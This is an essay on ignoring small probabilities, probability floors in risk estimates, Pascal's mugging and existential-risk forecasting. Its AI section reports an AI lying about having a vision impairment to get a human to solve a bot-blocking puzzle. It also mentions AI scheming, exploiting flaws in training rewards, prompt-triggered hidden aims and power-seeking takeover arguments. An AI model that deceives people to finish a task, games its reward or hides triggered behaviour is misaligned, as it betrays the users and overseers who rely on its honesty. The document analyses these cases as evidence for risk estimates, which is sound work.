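Bernoulli suggested treating very small probabilities as zero. The Comte de Buffon later proposed a threshold of 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within the next day, a risk he thought such men sensibly ignored. With this threshold, only the first 13 tosses count, and the game is worth about $13.

Pascal's mugging, which Yudkowsky named in 2007, is a modern version of the problem. Nick Bostrom turned it into a dialogue in which an unarmed mugger persuades Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising him an enormous reward. Suppose a stranger asks someone for $5 and promises to use magic to save 10³⁰ lives. If she gives this a probability of 10⁻²⁰, she has to value paying him as much as saving 10 billion lives. If she lowers the probability, he can promise to save more lives.

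Under Cromwell's rule, she can't justify keeping her $5 by setting her credence in the stranger's promise to zero. She could let her credence fall at least as fast as the promised reward grows, or hold that there is a limit to how valuable any outcome can be. She could also ignore small probabilities, which doesn't violate Cromwell's rule. She would keep her credence of 10⁻²⁰ and raise it if the stranger started performing miracles, but until then she would decide what to do with the $5 as if her credence were zero.

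Nicholas Smith defended a version of this idea in 2014. He argued that decision theory is meant to guide action, and that practical activities always allow some tolerance. A carpenter needn't cut a board to an infinitely precise length, and a rational person likewise needn't consider outcomes below some small probability. Bradley Monton, who revived Bernoulli's proposal in 2019, thinks people may reasonably differ about the threshold. He put his own at roughly one in two quadrillion, far lower than Buffon's.

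### A risk that disappears when someone divides it

A person who ignores every scenario with a probability below 0.5% would still consider a 4% risk of catastrophe, but if she divided it into ten scenarios of 0.4% each, she would ignore them all, although the danger is the same. Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000 has this problem even in the St Petersburg game. Every outcome from the fourteenth toss onwards has a probability below the threshold, but together they have a probability of 1 in 8,192, which is above it.

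Dividing time into shorter periods can also push a risk below the cutoff. A catastrophe with a 4% chance of happening this century has only about a one in a million chance of happening on any given day. If Buffon's 56-year-old has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying each day, he may be right not to worry about dying today, but his chance of dying within a year is about 3.6%. If he decided each morning whether to buy life insurance and ignored that day's risk, he would never buy it.

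The philosopher Petra Kosonen has examined how to formulate the rule to avoid such results. In the simplest version, which she calls naive discounting, a person ignores each outcome whose probability is below the threshold and maximizes expected value over the rest. Kosonen shows that the less plausible versions violate dominance, the principle that one option is better than another if it is at least as good whatever happens and better in some cases.

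Two dam designs show how this can happen. Both dams can fail in the same ten ways, each with a probability of 0.4%. Any failure of the first dam kills 1,000 people. The second dam kills 1,001 people if it fails in the first way, 1,002 if it fails in the second, and so on up to 1,010. Suppose someone defines outcomes by the number of deaths and ignores any outcome with a probability below 0.5%. She counts the first dam's 4% chance of 1,000 deaths, but ignores all ten of the second dam's outcomes because each has a probability of only 0.4%. She therefore chooses the second dam, even though it kills more people whichever way it fails.

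One fix, known as tail discounting, is to apply the cutoff to the tails of the whole range of outcomes. A person using this rule ranks the outcomes from worst to best, ignores the 0.5% of probability at each end, and calculates the expected value of the rest. For both dams, a 3.5% chance of failure still counts, however many scenarios she divides it into, so she chooses the first dam.

Tail discounting always removes the worst outcomes. If a dam has a 3.6% chance of killing 1,000 people and a 0.4% chance of killing a million, the rule excludes the second outcome, which accounts for 99% of expected deaths. Excluding such outcomes is how the rule avoids Pascal's mugging, but someone responsible for the people below the dam may want to count them.

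Another fix is to apply the cutoff to the total risk, so that a person ignores a catastrophe only if the combined probability of all the ways it could happen is below the cutoff. This deals with the ten scenarios of 0.4%, but she still has to choose which total to use. Extinction from asteroids this century may be below her cutoff while extinction from any cause is above it, and she could also add up the risk over a decade or over the whole future. The choice seems easiest when one precaution would address several risks. Someone deciding whether to store food for a global famine should add up the probabilities of all the disasters that could cause one.

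Kosonen argues that ignoring small probabilities wouldn't undermine the case for prioritizing the far future, which often rests on the risk of human extinction. She also finds that the better versions of the rule still violate the axiom of independence, which requires someone who prefers A to B to also prefer a one-in-four chance of A to a one-in-four chance of B.

Let A be a 1% chance of saving 1,000 lives, and let B save one life for certain. With a cutoff of 0.5%, a person using naive discounting prefers A to B. But she prefers a one-in-four chance of B to a one-in-four chance of A, because the latter is only a 0.25% chance of saving 1,000 lives, which she ignores. If she starts with the one-in-four chance of A, she will pay a little to exchange it for a one-in-four chance of B. If the one-in-four event then happens, she will pay again to exchange B for A, so she has paid twice to get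 back what she started with. If it doesn't happen, she has paid once for nothing. A person who foresaw the second exchange could refuse the first, but Kosonen considers several such ways of avoiding the loss and concludes that the money pump still counts against ignoring small probabilities.

### Fifty thousand trades

Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas describe a paradox that affects every theory about small probabilities, with or without a cutoff. A dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers her a ticket for ten years instead, with a 99.9% chance that it works. If she accepts, he offers 100 years with 99.9% of the previous chance, and so on. Each trade multiplies her reward by ten and removes a thousandth of her chance of getting it, so each seems excellent. After 50,000 trades she has a chance of less than one in 10²¹ of living for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, and will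 almost certainly die that night.

Beckstead and Thomas show that a theory must be reckless, be timid or reject transitivity. A reckless theory recommends every trade that offers vastly more for a slightly lower chance of getting it, while a timid theory rules out at least one such trade. Transitivity is the principle that if C is better than B and B is better than A, then C is better than A.

A cutoff makes a theory timid. With a cutoff of 0.5%, the dying person should refuse the 5,296th trade because it lowers her chance from 0.5003% to 0.4998%, and she would treat the new ticket as worthless. Monton's much lower threshold postpones the refusal until after 35,000 trades. The refusal looks arbitrary at either point, but anyone who objects to it has to accept recklessness or intransitivity instead. The paradox is therefore a weaker objection to cutoffs than their dependence on how people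 divide events, though only some versions of the rule have that dependence.

### What a cutoff can do about a floor

An engineer who drops a small contributor from a risk estimate predicts that the total will hardly change, and a colleague can check this by putting it back. Someone who ignores Pascal's mugger makes no such prediction. She may agree that his offer dominates the expected value and still refuse to act on it, so a better calculation can't show that she was wrong.

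The engineer's kind of cutoff doesn't correct the distortion caused by a floor. A cutoff of 0.1% removes none of the assessor's 17 scenarios, because she has assigned each one 0.5%, while a cutoff of 0.6% removes all 17 and lowers her total from 12.5% to 4%. Under the nuclear limits, she couldn't drop any of them, because each contributes 4% of her 12.5% total and the limit is 1%. The cumulative test is calculated from the listed probabilities, so it can't correct inflated ones.

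If she instead assigned each of the 17 scenarios a probability of one in a million, she could drop them all. She needs to correct the floor before she applies the cutoff, and after that correction the cutoff makes little difference.

A cutoff for decisions has even less effect when probabilities have a floor, because the floor keeps every probability above the cutoff. Someone who never assigns a probability below 0.5% must assign at least 0.5% to the mugger's promise. Any promise worth more than $1,000 would then justify handing over $5, so the mugger doesn't need to promise 10³⁰ lives.

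### Small chances of ruin

Nassim Taleb opposes ignoring small probabilities when everything is at stake. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) distinguish ordinary harm from ruin, which is total and irreversible, such as the extinction of humanity. A gambler can recover from losing half his money but not from losing all of it, because he then has nothing left to bet.

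One argument against cutoffs is that small risks of ruin accumulate. If an activity has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing ruin each time, doing it once may look reasonable. But the chance of ruin is 63% after 10,000 repetitions and more than 99% after 50,000. Anyone who keeps repeating the activity because each risk is below a cutoff will almost certainly be ruined eventually. Proponents of this argument also treat ruin as an infinite loss because it is permanent, so any probability above zero gives an infinite expected loss that no benefit can outweigh. They conclude that people who propose an activity with a suspected risk of ruin should have to show that it is safe, and that a good record so far isn't enough.

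The argument from accumulation is a strong objection to judging each exposure separately, and it fits Buffon's 56-year-old well. But it assumes that the risk doesn't shrink quickly. If the chance of ruin is 1 in 10,000 in the first year and halves every year after that, the total over all future time is below 1 in 5,000. A constant yearly risk leads to ruin eventually, but the chance of ruin over the next century is about 9.5% if the yearly risk is one in a thousand and about one in 10 million if it is one in a billion. Taleb and colleagues say that people must treat "any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable", which would mean treating these two risks alike.

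If ruin has an infinite cost, any two options that carry some chance of it both have an infinite expected cost. We then can't use expected cost to tell which is worse, even if one chance is 50% and the other is one in a billion. For example, rockets that can push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it, so there is some risk of ruin whether or not we build them. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein similarly argues that strong precautionary principles forbid every course of action, including doing nothing, because every option carries risks. He does accept a narrower principle for catastrophes.

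Taleb and his colleagues try to avoid paralysis by limiting the precautionary principle to harm that can spread through a whole system. They leave most decisions to ordinary cost-benefit analysis, including those about nuclear energy, whose dangers they consider comparatively limited and well understood. They do apply the principle to genetically modified crops, which has been the most disputed part of the paper. The US National Academies reported in 2016 that they had found no substantiated evidence that the modified crops on the market were riskier for human health than conventional ones. Taleb and his colleagues can answer that evidence of ruin would come too late. But critics can reply that this is also true of a new conventional crop, so both sides need an argument about how the harm would spread.

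Taleb and colleagues also accept that some risks have practically zero probability. Their example is natural variation, since the Earth has survived trillions of variations a day for three billion years. So even they leave out some scenarios and apply their rule only to "genuine" risks. An assessor can't use a probability floor to show that a risk is genuine, because the floor applies whatever the evidence.

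## Telling caution from evidence in a finished estimate

A cutoff can't correct a floor, so someone has to find the floor first. This is hard for a reader who sees only the finished total, and almost as hard for the assessor, who may have applied a floor without deciding to. Five tests can help. The first takes a few minutes and shows whether the other four are worth doing.

### Lower the unsupported entries

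The reader sorts the list into scenarios with and without event-specific evidence, changes every entry in the second group to one in a million, and adds up the list again. The assessor's total falls from 12.5% to just over 4%, so the other tests are worth doing. If it had fallen only from 4.17% to 4%, the reader could stop here. One in a million is an arbitrary choice, but using one in a billion instead would change the new total by less than 0.002 percentage points.

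Sorting caution from evidence takes some judgement, since an assessor can attach a paragraph of background to any scenario. A good check is whether the same paragraph would support a different scenario just as well. For example, "Technology is advancing quickly" would support nearly every scenario on a list of technological disasters.

The remaining 4% isn't a corrected estimate, because a scenario can be likely even if nobody has studied it. For a new dam in 1980, this test might have given a risk of one in a million, when the recorded rate was about 1 in 300, more than 3,000 times higher.

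### Ask about events with known answers

A forecaster's track record is a poor way to tell whether they avoid giving probabilities below some minimum. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never reports less than 1%. They forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. The accurate forecaster would need around a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of getting the better logarithmic score, and around a trillion for a score based on squared errors.

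The numbers are so large partly because only one event in a hundred falls below the floor, and partly because the two forecasters face different events, so luck affects their scores more than the difference between their methods does. If they forecast the same events, all with true probabilities below 1%, roughly a thousand events would be enough under the logarithmic score. Control questions are even quicker because the reader already knows the answers.

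The assessor who made the list should therefore also rate some scenarios that nobody believes, such as Thorstad's compulsory Christmas carols, and some rare events with known rates. Suppose she gives 0.5% both to the carols and to an American's lifetime chance of dying from lightning, which is about 1 in 300,000. Her estimate for lightning is 1,500 times too high. If she also gives 0.5% to each of her 17 scenarios, a reader learns only that she thinks they are unlikely.

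Controls can also distinguish a deliberate minimum from random error. If she refuses to go below 0.5%, she should still answer correctly about an event with a known rate of 1%. If she misreads 0.5% of her memories, as in Costello and Watts's model, her answers should average about 1.5%. In that case, her estimates for the three supported scenarios are probably too high as well, and the same correction would lower their total from 4% to about 2.5%.

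The test fails if she recognizes the controls. She may write zero for the carols and still give 0.5% to anything that sounds serious, so some of the invented scenarios should sound serious too. She may also remember the lightning figure from a newspaper, in which case her answer would be weak evidence of how she judges a disaster when she has no figure to recall.

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, report that a few hours of basic training can teach most people to judge their own uncertainty reliably. Few people who publish personal estimates of existential risk mention having had such training, and skill with ordinary questions may not carry over to these estimates anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will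 land within a year.

### Separate the starting credence from the evidence

For each supported scenario, the assessor writes down her credence before the specific evidence and the Bayes factor she gives that evidence. Her largest scenario has a probability of 2%, or odds of 1 to 49. The table shows how strong the evidence must have been to raise various starting credences to 2%.

| Credence before the evidence | Bayes factor needed to reach 2% |
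|---|---|
| 2% | 1 |
| 1% | 2 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 204 |
| One in a million | About 20,400 |

In the top row, the evidence did not change her estimate, so her 2% has no more support than the 17 floors. If she claims a Bayes factor of 204, a critic can ask which observations are 204 times more probable if the disaster is going to happen than if it isn't. A reader who accepts that factor but starts from a prior of one in a million ends up at about 0.02%.

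Beard and colleagues describe a related method, evidential reasoning, from work by Bruce Tonn and Dorian Stiefel. The assessor states how far each piece of evidence supports survival and how far it supports extinction, setting aside her prior beliefs. The two numbers needn't add up to 100%. Given evidence that humans adapt well to environmental change, she might assign 30% to survival over the next 1,000 years and 10% to extinction, leaving the other 60% uncommitted. She then combines the pieces with a formula. According to Beard and colleagues, nobody had yet applied the method well to existential risk.

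The weakness of this test is that the estimator already knows the evidence, so she can pick a starting credence that gives the answer she wants. With so little data about existential risk, the starting credence may decide the result, and a minimum probability set out of caution can go unnoticed in it. Someone who starts every scenario at 1% and finds weak evidence for each, with a Bayes factor of 2, will report about 2% for all of them.

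### Change the time span or the severity

The assessor now estimates the same scenarios for the next decade instead of the century. If the yearly risk is constant, her largest scenario should fall from 2% to about 0.2%. If the 0.5% entries stay at 0.5%, they are probably floors. Taken literally, those 17 entries would give a combined chance of 8.5% every decade, or about 59% over a century, but her original estimate for the century was 8.5%.

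She can change the severity in the same way. A disaster that kills everyone also kills a billion people, so the probability of at least a billion deaths can't be lower than the probability of extinction and should usually be much higher. If she writes 0.5% for both, she implies that any such disaster that kills a billion people will kill everyone.

Some sound estimates stay the same when the time period or death toll changes, though. If a comet will either hit the Earth in five years or miss it for good, the chance is the same for a decade as for a century. If a danger would kill either everyone or hardly anyone, the chance that it kills half of humanity is the same as the chance that it kills everyone. So the reader should ask why a number didn't change, and accept an answer that is specific to the scenario. The estimator should give the two estimates some weeks apart, so that she can't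 easily adjust the second to match the first.

### Merge the unsupported scenarios

Finally, the assessor replaces the 17 entries with a single one, "any of these 17 disasters", and estimates its probability from scratch. If she says 1%, her total is now 5%, and 7.5 of the original 8.5 percentage points came from listing the disasters separately.

One merger may not be enough, because she might give the new entry her usual 0.5%. Trying several groupings shows more:

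| Entries used for the same 17 scenarios | Their total with a 0.5% floor | Their total if she really thinks it is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 8.5% | 1% |
| 4 | 2% | 1% |
| 1 | 0.5% | 1% |

A real opinion about the total stays roughly the same however she groups them.

Merging can also make an estimate too low, as it did for the students and mechanics who overlooked the missing branches of a fault tree. Whether the estimator counts ways to fail or ways to succeed also affects the result. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote a report on AI systems that seek power. According to the summary *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 at roughly 5%, and a year later at more than 10%. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects that Carlsmith considers how humanity might avoid catastrophe, when he should consider how humanity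 could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. The reviewer thinks this may bias Carlsmith and his readers towards low numbers.

A risk estimate could depend heavily on whether the assessor lists the steps needed for disaster or the steps needed for safety. If a disaster needs five failures and she gives each a 50% chance, the risk is about 3%. If lasting safety needs five successes and she gives each a 90% chance, the risk is 41%. Neither set of numbers looks unreasonable on its own, so an assessor who gets such different answers should work out which steps are necessary before she reports either.

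### The three AI scenarios

The commenter under Chau's essay in From the New World gave no probabilities for the three AI scenarios: a system trained towards a wrong goal, a destructive system built on purpose, and a system with hidden aims triggered by a prompt. The tests can still show what kind of evidence would justify a probability for each.

Each scenario has two parts:

P(catastrophe) = P(behaviour) × P(catastrophe given the behaviour)

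Experiments and incident reports mostly bear on the first factor. Suppose someone is already 80% sure that AI systems will sometimes deceive people to reach a goal. Seeing one do it raises the first factor to 100%, which multiplies her estimate of the risk by 1.25. It can raise her estimate further only if she also learns something about the second factor.

80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* opens with a case from early 2023, in which an AI that couldn't solve a visual puzzle meant to block bots hired a human worker to do it. When the worker asked whether he was dealing with a robot, the AI claimed to have a vision impairment. The article accepts that this lie was not a huge deal on its own. If such lies would turn up in 90% of futures that end in catastrophe and 60% of the others, the Bayes factor is only 1.5.

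The evidence had broadened by 2026. In a discussion of titotal's *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (2026), the commenter Jack_S points to research on whether AI helps people engineer pandemics, to observed hacking abilities, and to signs of misalignment and scheming. The first two bear on deliberate misuse and the third on the other scenarios. Jack_S says these findings add to a strong theoretical case that an AI catastrophe is possible. They make the behaviour harder to dismiss, but a catastrophe can be possible and still have only a one in a million chance of happening.

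| Scenario | Evidence that the behaviour occurs | Evidence that it would end in catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong goal | A system exploits a flaw in its training reward, or deceives people to finish a task | Systems with many different goals seek power over people and can keep it when people resist |
| Deliberate destructive use | People with AI get further towards a weapon than similar people without it | The help covers the hardest steps, and the weapon could reach nearly everyone despite defences |
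| Hidden aims | A prompt brings out harmful conduct that ordinary testing missed | The aims arise without anyone planting them, and people can't contain the systems that have them |

The argument that AI systems with wrong goals would cause a catastrophe usually relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for almost any goal. Carlsmith reasons that systems able to plan will therefore tend to seek power by default. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replies that the argument needs a strong version of this idea, which its leading defences don't establish. Power can be useful for many goals without every capable system pursuing it to the point of disempowering humanity. If Thorstad is right, the catastrophe is still possible, but evidence that systems learn wrong goals raises its probability much less.

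A commenter on Chau's essay also says that *Homo sapiens* was smarter than the other hominids and exterminated them, and asks why that doesn't count as evidence. If that is what happened, it is some evidence, because a more intelligent group destroyed less intelligent ones. But it is one case, and those groups evolved separately and competed for land and food, whereas people train AI systems and choose what to use them for. It also bears on the wrong-goal and hidden-aims scenarios in the same way, so an assessor shouldn't count it as two pieces of evidence.

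The best-documented argument about deliberate destruction concerns engineered pandemics, with or without AI. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord estimates the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 10,000 from natural ones, so he clearly does not assign every risk at least 1%. In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, Thorstad (2023) examines the book's arguments and finds too little support for either figure.

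Ord argues from the fossil record that the risk of extinction from natural pandemics used to be below 1 in 2,000 per century, and that modern conditions are unlikely to have made it 20 times higher. Thorstad accepts this as a reason to think the risk is low, but sees no argument for Ord's specific estimate of 1 in 10,000.

For engineered pandemics, Ord points to rapid progress in biotechnology, the growing number of people who can use its tools, laboratory escapes, and a Soviet weapons programme with 9,000 scientists. Thorstad answers that none of this gets close to extinction. A thousand-page report for the US government on experiments that give pathogens new abilities modelled at most 80 million deaths. One weapons expert thought the Soviet programme never produced anything that would have changed the outcome of a battle.

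A commenter objects that amateur biology in 2085 may be far more dangerous than today's, and that nobody can have empirical support for this because 2085 hasn't happened yet. That is a fair reply to a demand for past cases, but it means Ord's figure depends on an argument about what future tools will allow, and Thorstad complains that the book gives very little of that argument. AI could be part of the argument if it helped people with the steps where earlier programmes failed. Evidence that an AI answers biology questions well wouldn't be enough, because the people who failed may have been stuck on laboratory work.

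The hidden-aims scenario needs the most care, because researchers can produce the behaviour themselves. If they train a system to misbehave whenever a certain phrase appears, and it does, they have shown that a prompt can trigger hidden behaviour, but not that hidden aims arise by accident. A system that developed such aims without anyone's help would be much stronger evidence for the scenario, but one harmful response would not by itself be a catastrophe. An assessor would also need to know how many copies of the system the prompt could affect, what those copies could do, and how quickly people would notice.

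The commenter could then try a control, such as a system that turns destructive only when someone asks it about medieval lace. That scenario is a tiny part of the general hidden-aims scenario, so if both get the same number, the number is a floor. The commenter's answers should also differ between 2030 and 2100, and between a thousand deaths and extinction. Merging overlapping scenarios matters too, because a system with hidden aims may be one that learned a wrong goal, and both scenarios require AI that can overpower everyone who tries to stop it.

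So the commenter has specific arguments for all three scenarios and needn't rely only on a reluctance to write zero. But that reluctance can still affect the second factor. Someone may have excellent evidence that AI systems deceive people, but give a 1% chance of catastrophe in that case only because she wouldn't go any lower.

### The dispute over published estimates

*Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad, 2022) lists three very high published estimates of existential risk. Ord gives a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe by 2100, the astronomer Martin Rees gave a 50% chance that civilization will collapse by then, and the median answer at a 2008 conference in Oxford was a 19% chance of human extinction. These estimates are for disasters of different severity, so they support each other less than they may seem to. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk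 estimates* quotes Ord's warning that his numbers aren't completely objective and are meant to show the right order of magnitude.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that probabilities of extinction caused by AI are too unreliable for governments to use. In their view, a forecaster can try to persuade a sceptic by counting similar past events, as insurers do with car accidents, by using a well-tested theory, or by relying on personal judgement. Estimates of asteroid risk combine the first two, since astronomers can count small impacts and calculate what a large one would do. Narayanan and Kapoor find neither comparable events nor a good theory for AI, so forecasters have to rely on personal judgement, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

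Narayanan and Kapoor point to how widely the judgements vary. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of AI extinction by 2100 at 12% or more and a quarter put it at 0.25% or less, while three quarters of the superforecasters put it at 1% or less. The public's typical answer also depended greatly on the format of the question. They suspect that people who already worry about AI are more likely to work on it or take up forecasting, which would raise the average estimate.

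AI as Normal Technology also argues that the logarithmic score pushes forecasters' estimates upwards because it penalises low numbers so heavily, though the paper concedes in a footnote that the score rewards reporting the mean of one's beliefs. A forecaster who gives 90% weight to a risk of one in a million and 10% to a risk of 1% should therefore report about 0.1%. As with the ten models of extinction risk, that estimate is biased only if she has no good reason for the 10%.

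Their objection is mainly political. They believe a government that restricts what people may do owes those people reasons, and they don't think an unexplained 10% estimate is a reason. They largely agree that unique events can have probabilities, and they welcome forecasts of nearer events such as AI's economic effects. They also want policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible.

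One reader asks how Narayanan and Kapoor can be so confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk if nobody can estimate that risk. The reader adds that good policies should also help if the risk is high. This objection seems right. An unreliable estimate of 10% doesn't support an estimate of one in a million, and people who oppose a precaution also need an argument.

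Beard and colleagues compare methods instead of disputing a particular number. Of the 66 sources they reviewed, 45%, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument. The table gives some of their grades, which they describe as informal.

| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
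| One person's opinion | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Survey of opinions | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Structured work with experts | Medium to high | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Adapted large-scale models | High | High | Very low | High |

Beard and colleagues find no method that is best at everything, and the easiest methods tend to be the weakest. Formal models don't guarantee reliable estimates either. Two teams using the same simple model of a laboratory accident that starts an influenza pandemic got answers that differed by more than seven orders of magnitude. The review by Beard and colleagues appeared in 2020, so it omits later work on AI such as Carlsmith's report.

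Exaggerated estimates may not help the people who use them to argue for action. Thorstad considers a simple model in which every century has the same value v and the same extinction risk r. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r, or four centuries' worth if r is 20% and 999 if r is 0.1%. Halving this century's risk raises the chance of survival by r/2, and survival is worth v/r, counting this century, so the gain is v/2 whatever r is. The result changes if the risk will soon fall to a much lower level, so people who give high estimates need that further claim, which Thorstad doubts, to show that reducing the risk is enormously valuable.

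### Picking the largest of many noisy estimates

Even an assessor who sets no probability floor is likely to overestimate the scenario she ranks first, because overestimating a scenario moves it up the ranking. Suppose one scenario has a true probability of 0.25% and another has 1%. If she estimates the first at 2% and the second at 1.1%, she will wrongly rank the first higher. Statisticians call this selection effect the optimizer's curse.

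titotal simulated the effect for existential risks. The simulation makes these assumptions:

- An evaluator considers 100 threats.
- Their true probabilities follow a power law that starts at one in 10 million, so threats with probabilities ten times higher are about ten times rarer.
- Each estimate is the true probability multiplied by a random error, which is equally likely to raise or lower it. About 68% of estimates are within a factor of 100 of the truth.
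- The evaluator picks the threat with the highest estimate.

Over thousands of runs, the median overestimate of the top threat was a factor of about 60,000. The threat typically appeared to have a probability of around 1% when the truth was nearer one in a million. An overestimate of about this size is expected, because the largest of 100 random errors usually lies about two and a half standard deviations above the middle. Each standard deviation here is a factor of 100, so the largest error multiplies a threat's probability by roughly 100,000.

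With only 10 threats, the overestimate was a factor of about 1,000, and with 1,000 threats it was about a million. The curse also pushes speculative threats up the ranking. In another version, estimates were typically off by a factor of 10 for the well-studied half of the threats and by a factor of 100 for the speculative half. The top speculative threat looked 175 times as dangerous as the top well-studied one, but in the median case the well-studied one was actually four times as dangerous.

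The commenter dan.pandori replied that the assumptions explain the whole result. The true probabilities mostly lie within a factor of 100 of each other, while the estimates can be wrong by many more orders of magnitude, so the errors inevitably determine the ranking. titotal then ran a milder version, with more variation between threats and smaller errors, and the median overestimate was still more than a factor of 100. To justify the size of the errors, titotal notes that answers to some survey questions differ by 11 orders of magnitude. But those surveys include people who thought about the question for only a minute, so the spread of answers doesn't measure how wrong a careful assessor would be.

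Jack_S objects that the model practically rules out high-probability threats from the start, and that its evaluator never learns from evidence. He adds that several people came to worry about AI independently, often before anyone had ranked it against other risks. titotal's post partly anticipates this, suggesting that early overestimates spread through a close-knit community, and that people get asked about AI because others have already ranked it highly. The simulation can't settle which history is correct, but it shows that a top ranking is weak evidence of a high probability when the estimates are very noisy. The figure of 60,000 shouldn't be treated as a correction factor.

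The curse affects the top of a list and a floor mostly affects the bottom, so the same list can have both problems. To check for the curse, an assessor can ask a colleague who hasn't seen her list to estimate only the scenario she ranked first. The colleague's error didn't influence which scenario was chosen, so it is no more likely to be high than low, unless the two of them share the same mistaken beliefs. Another commenter, MaxReith, points out that if all the estimates are equally noisy, the threat with the highest estimate can still be the best one to work on. Its estimated probability may still be far too high.

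### What follows from refusing a number

Defenders of estimates have two main replies. One is that there can be evidence about a risk even without frequency data. Suppose an asteroid of a certain size has a 0.4% chance of hitting the Earth each year. A century of records would have a 67% chance of showing no impact, but it might contain several near misses, and the risk analyst Gordon Woo argues for counting those. Knowledge of how a disaster would have to work is also evidence.

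Beard and colleagues describe how David Manheim got such evidence from infectious disease experts who denied that a natural disease could ever kill a billion people. He pointed out that other natural events could be that destructive and asked for a fundamental reason why a disease couldn't. Then he had them work out what properties such a disease would need. Afterwards, only one still called it impossible, and that expert now argued that public health measures would always stop such a disease in time. Imagining the disease in detail may have raised the others' estimates more than it should have, but a critic could now examine the reasons behind the answers, which isn't possible when an expert gives only a number, whether zero or 1%.

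The other reply is that a decision implies a probability even when nobody states one. Suppose a city can spend $10 million to remove any risk that a dam will fail, and a failure would cost $1 billion. If the city cares only about expected cost, it should pay when the risk is above 1%. If it declines to estimate the risk and keeps the money, it has acted as if the risk were below 1%.

The council's decision reveals only whether it is acting on a probability above or below 1%, which is less than defenders of this argument sometimes suggest. If every reasonable estimate is below 1%, the council needn't choose between 0.1% and one in a million. That fits Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to look for policies that work across a range of estimates. The precise number matters when the range includes 1%, and then a floor of 0.5% on each of several scenarios can easily decide whether the city pays.

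### A reporting format

An assessor can avoid much of this trouble by reporting evidence-based risk, model doubt and unlisted scenarios on separate lines. Suppose she estimates a 4% risk from the three supported scenarios but thinks there is a 10% chance that her analysis of them is seriously wrong. If it is, similar past disasters suggest the risk from the three is 6%. Her estimate for them becomes 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 6%, or 4.2%. She also finds that one in ten similar past disasters had a cause missing from earlier lists, which suggests adding about another 0.5 points for unlisted scenarios.

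| Part of the estimate | Amount | Basis | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence-based risk | 4% | Three scenarios, each with a starting credence and a Bayes factor | Medium |
| Model doubt | +0.2 points | 10% chance of a serious error, with a 6% risk in that case | Low |
| Unlisted and unsupported scenarios | +0.5 points | Share of past disasters with causes missing from earlier lists | Low |
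| Total | About 4.7% | | |

The adjustment for model doubt can also be negative, as it would be here if the estimate from similar disasters were 2% instead of 6%. She can name the 17 unsupported scenarios below the table without giving each one a probability. If she has no basis for the third line, she can leave it blank and report "4.2%, not counting unlisted scenarios".

The last column follows the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose reports use one set of terms for likelihood and another for confidence in the finding. Beard and colleagues recommend this practice. It is especially useful against floors, because people often raise a small number only to show that they are unsure of it. With a separate column, the assessor can instead write "one in a million, low confidence".

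An assessor should state the period and severity above the table, along with the precautions she assumes. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay shows why with the example of an asteroid that people could certainly deflect. If they are going to deflect it, the risk is close to zero, but that is no reason to cancel the mission. Beard and colleagues generally assume that people will go on reducing risks about as much as they do now. An assessor who assumes the same should say so, and should give a second estimate without a precaution if someone is deciding whether to pay for it.
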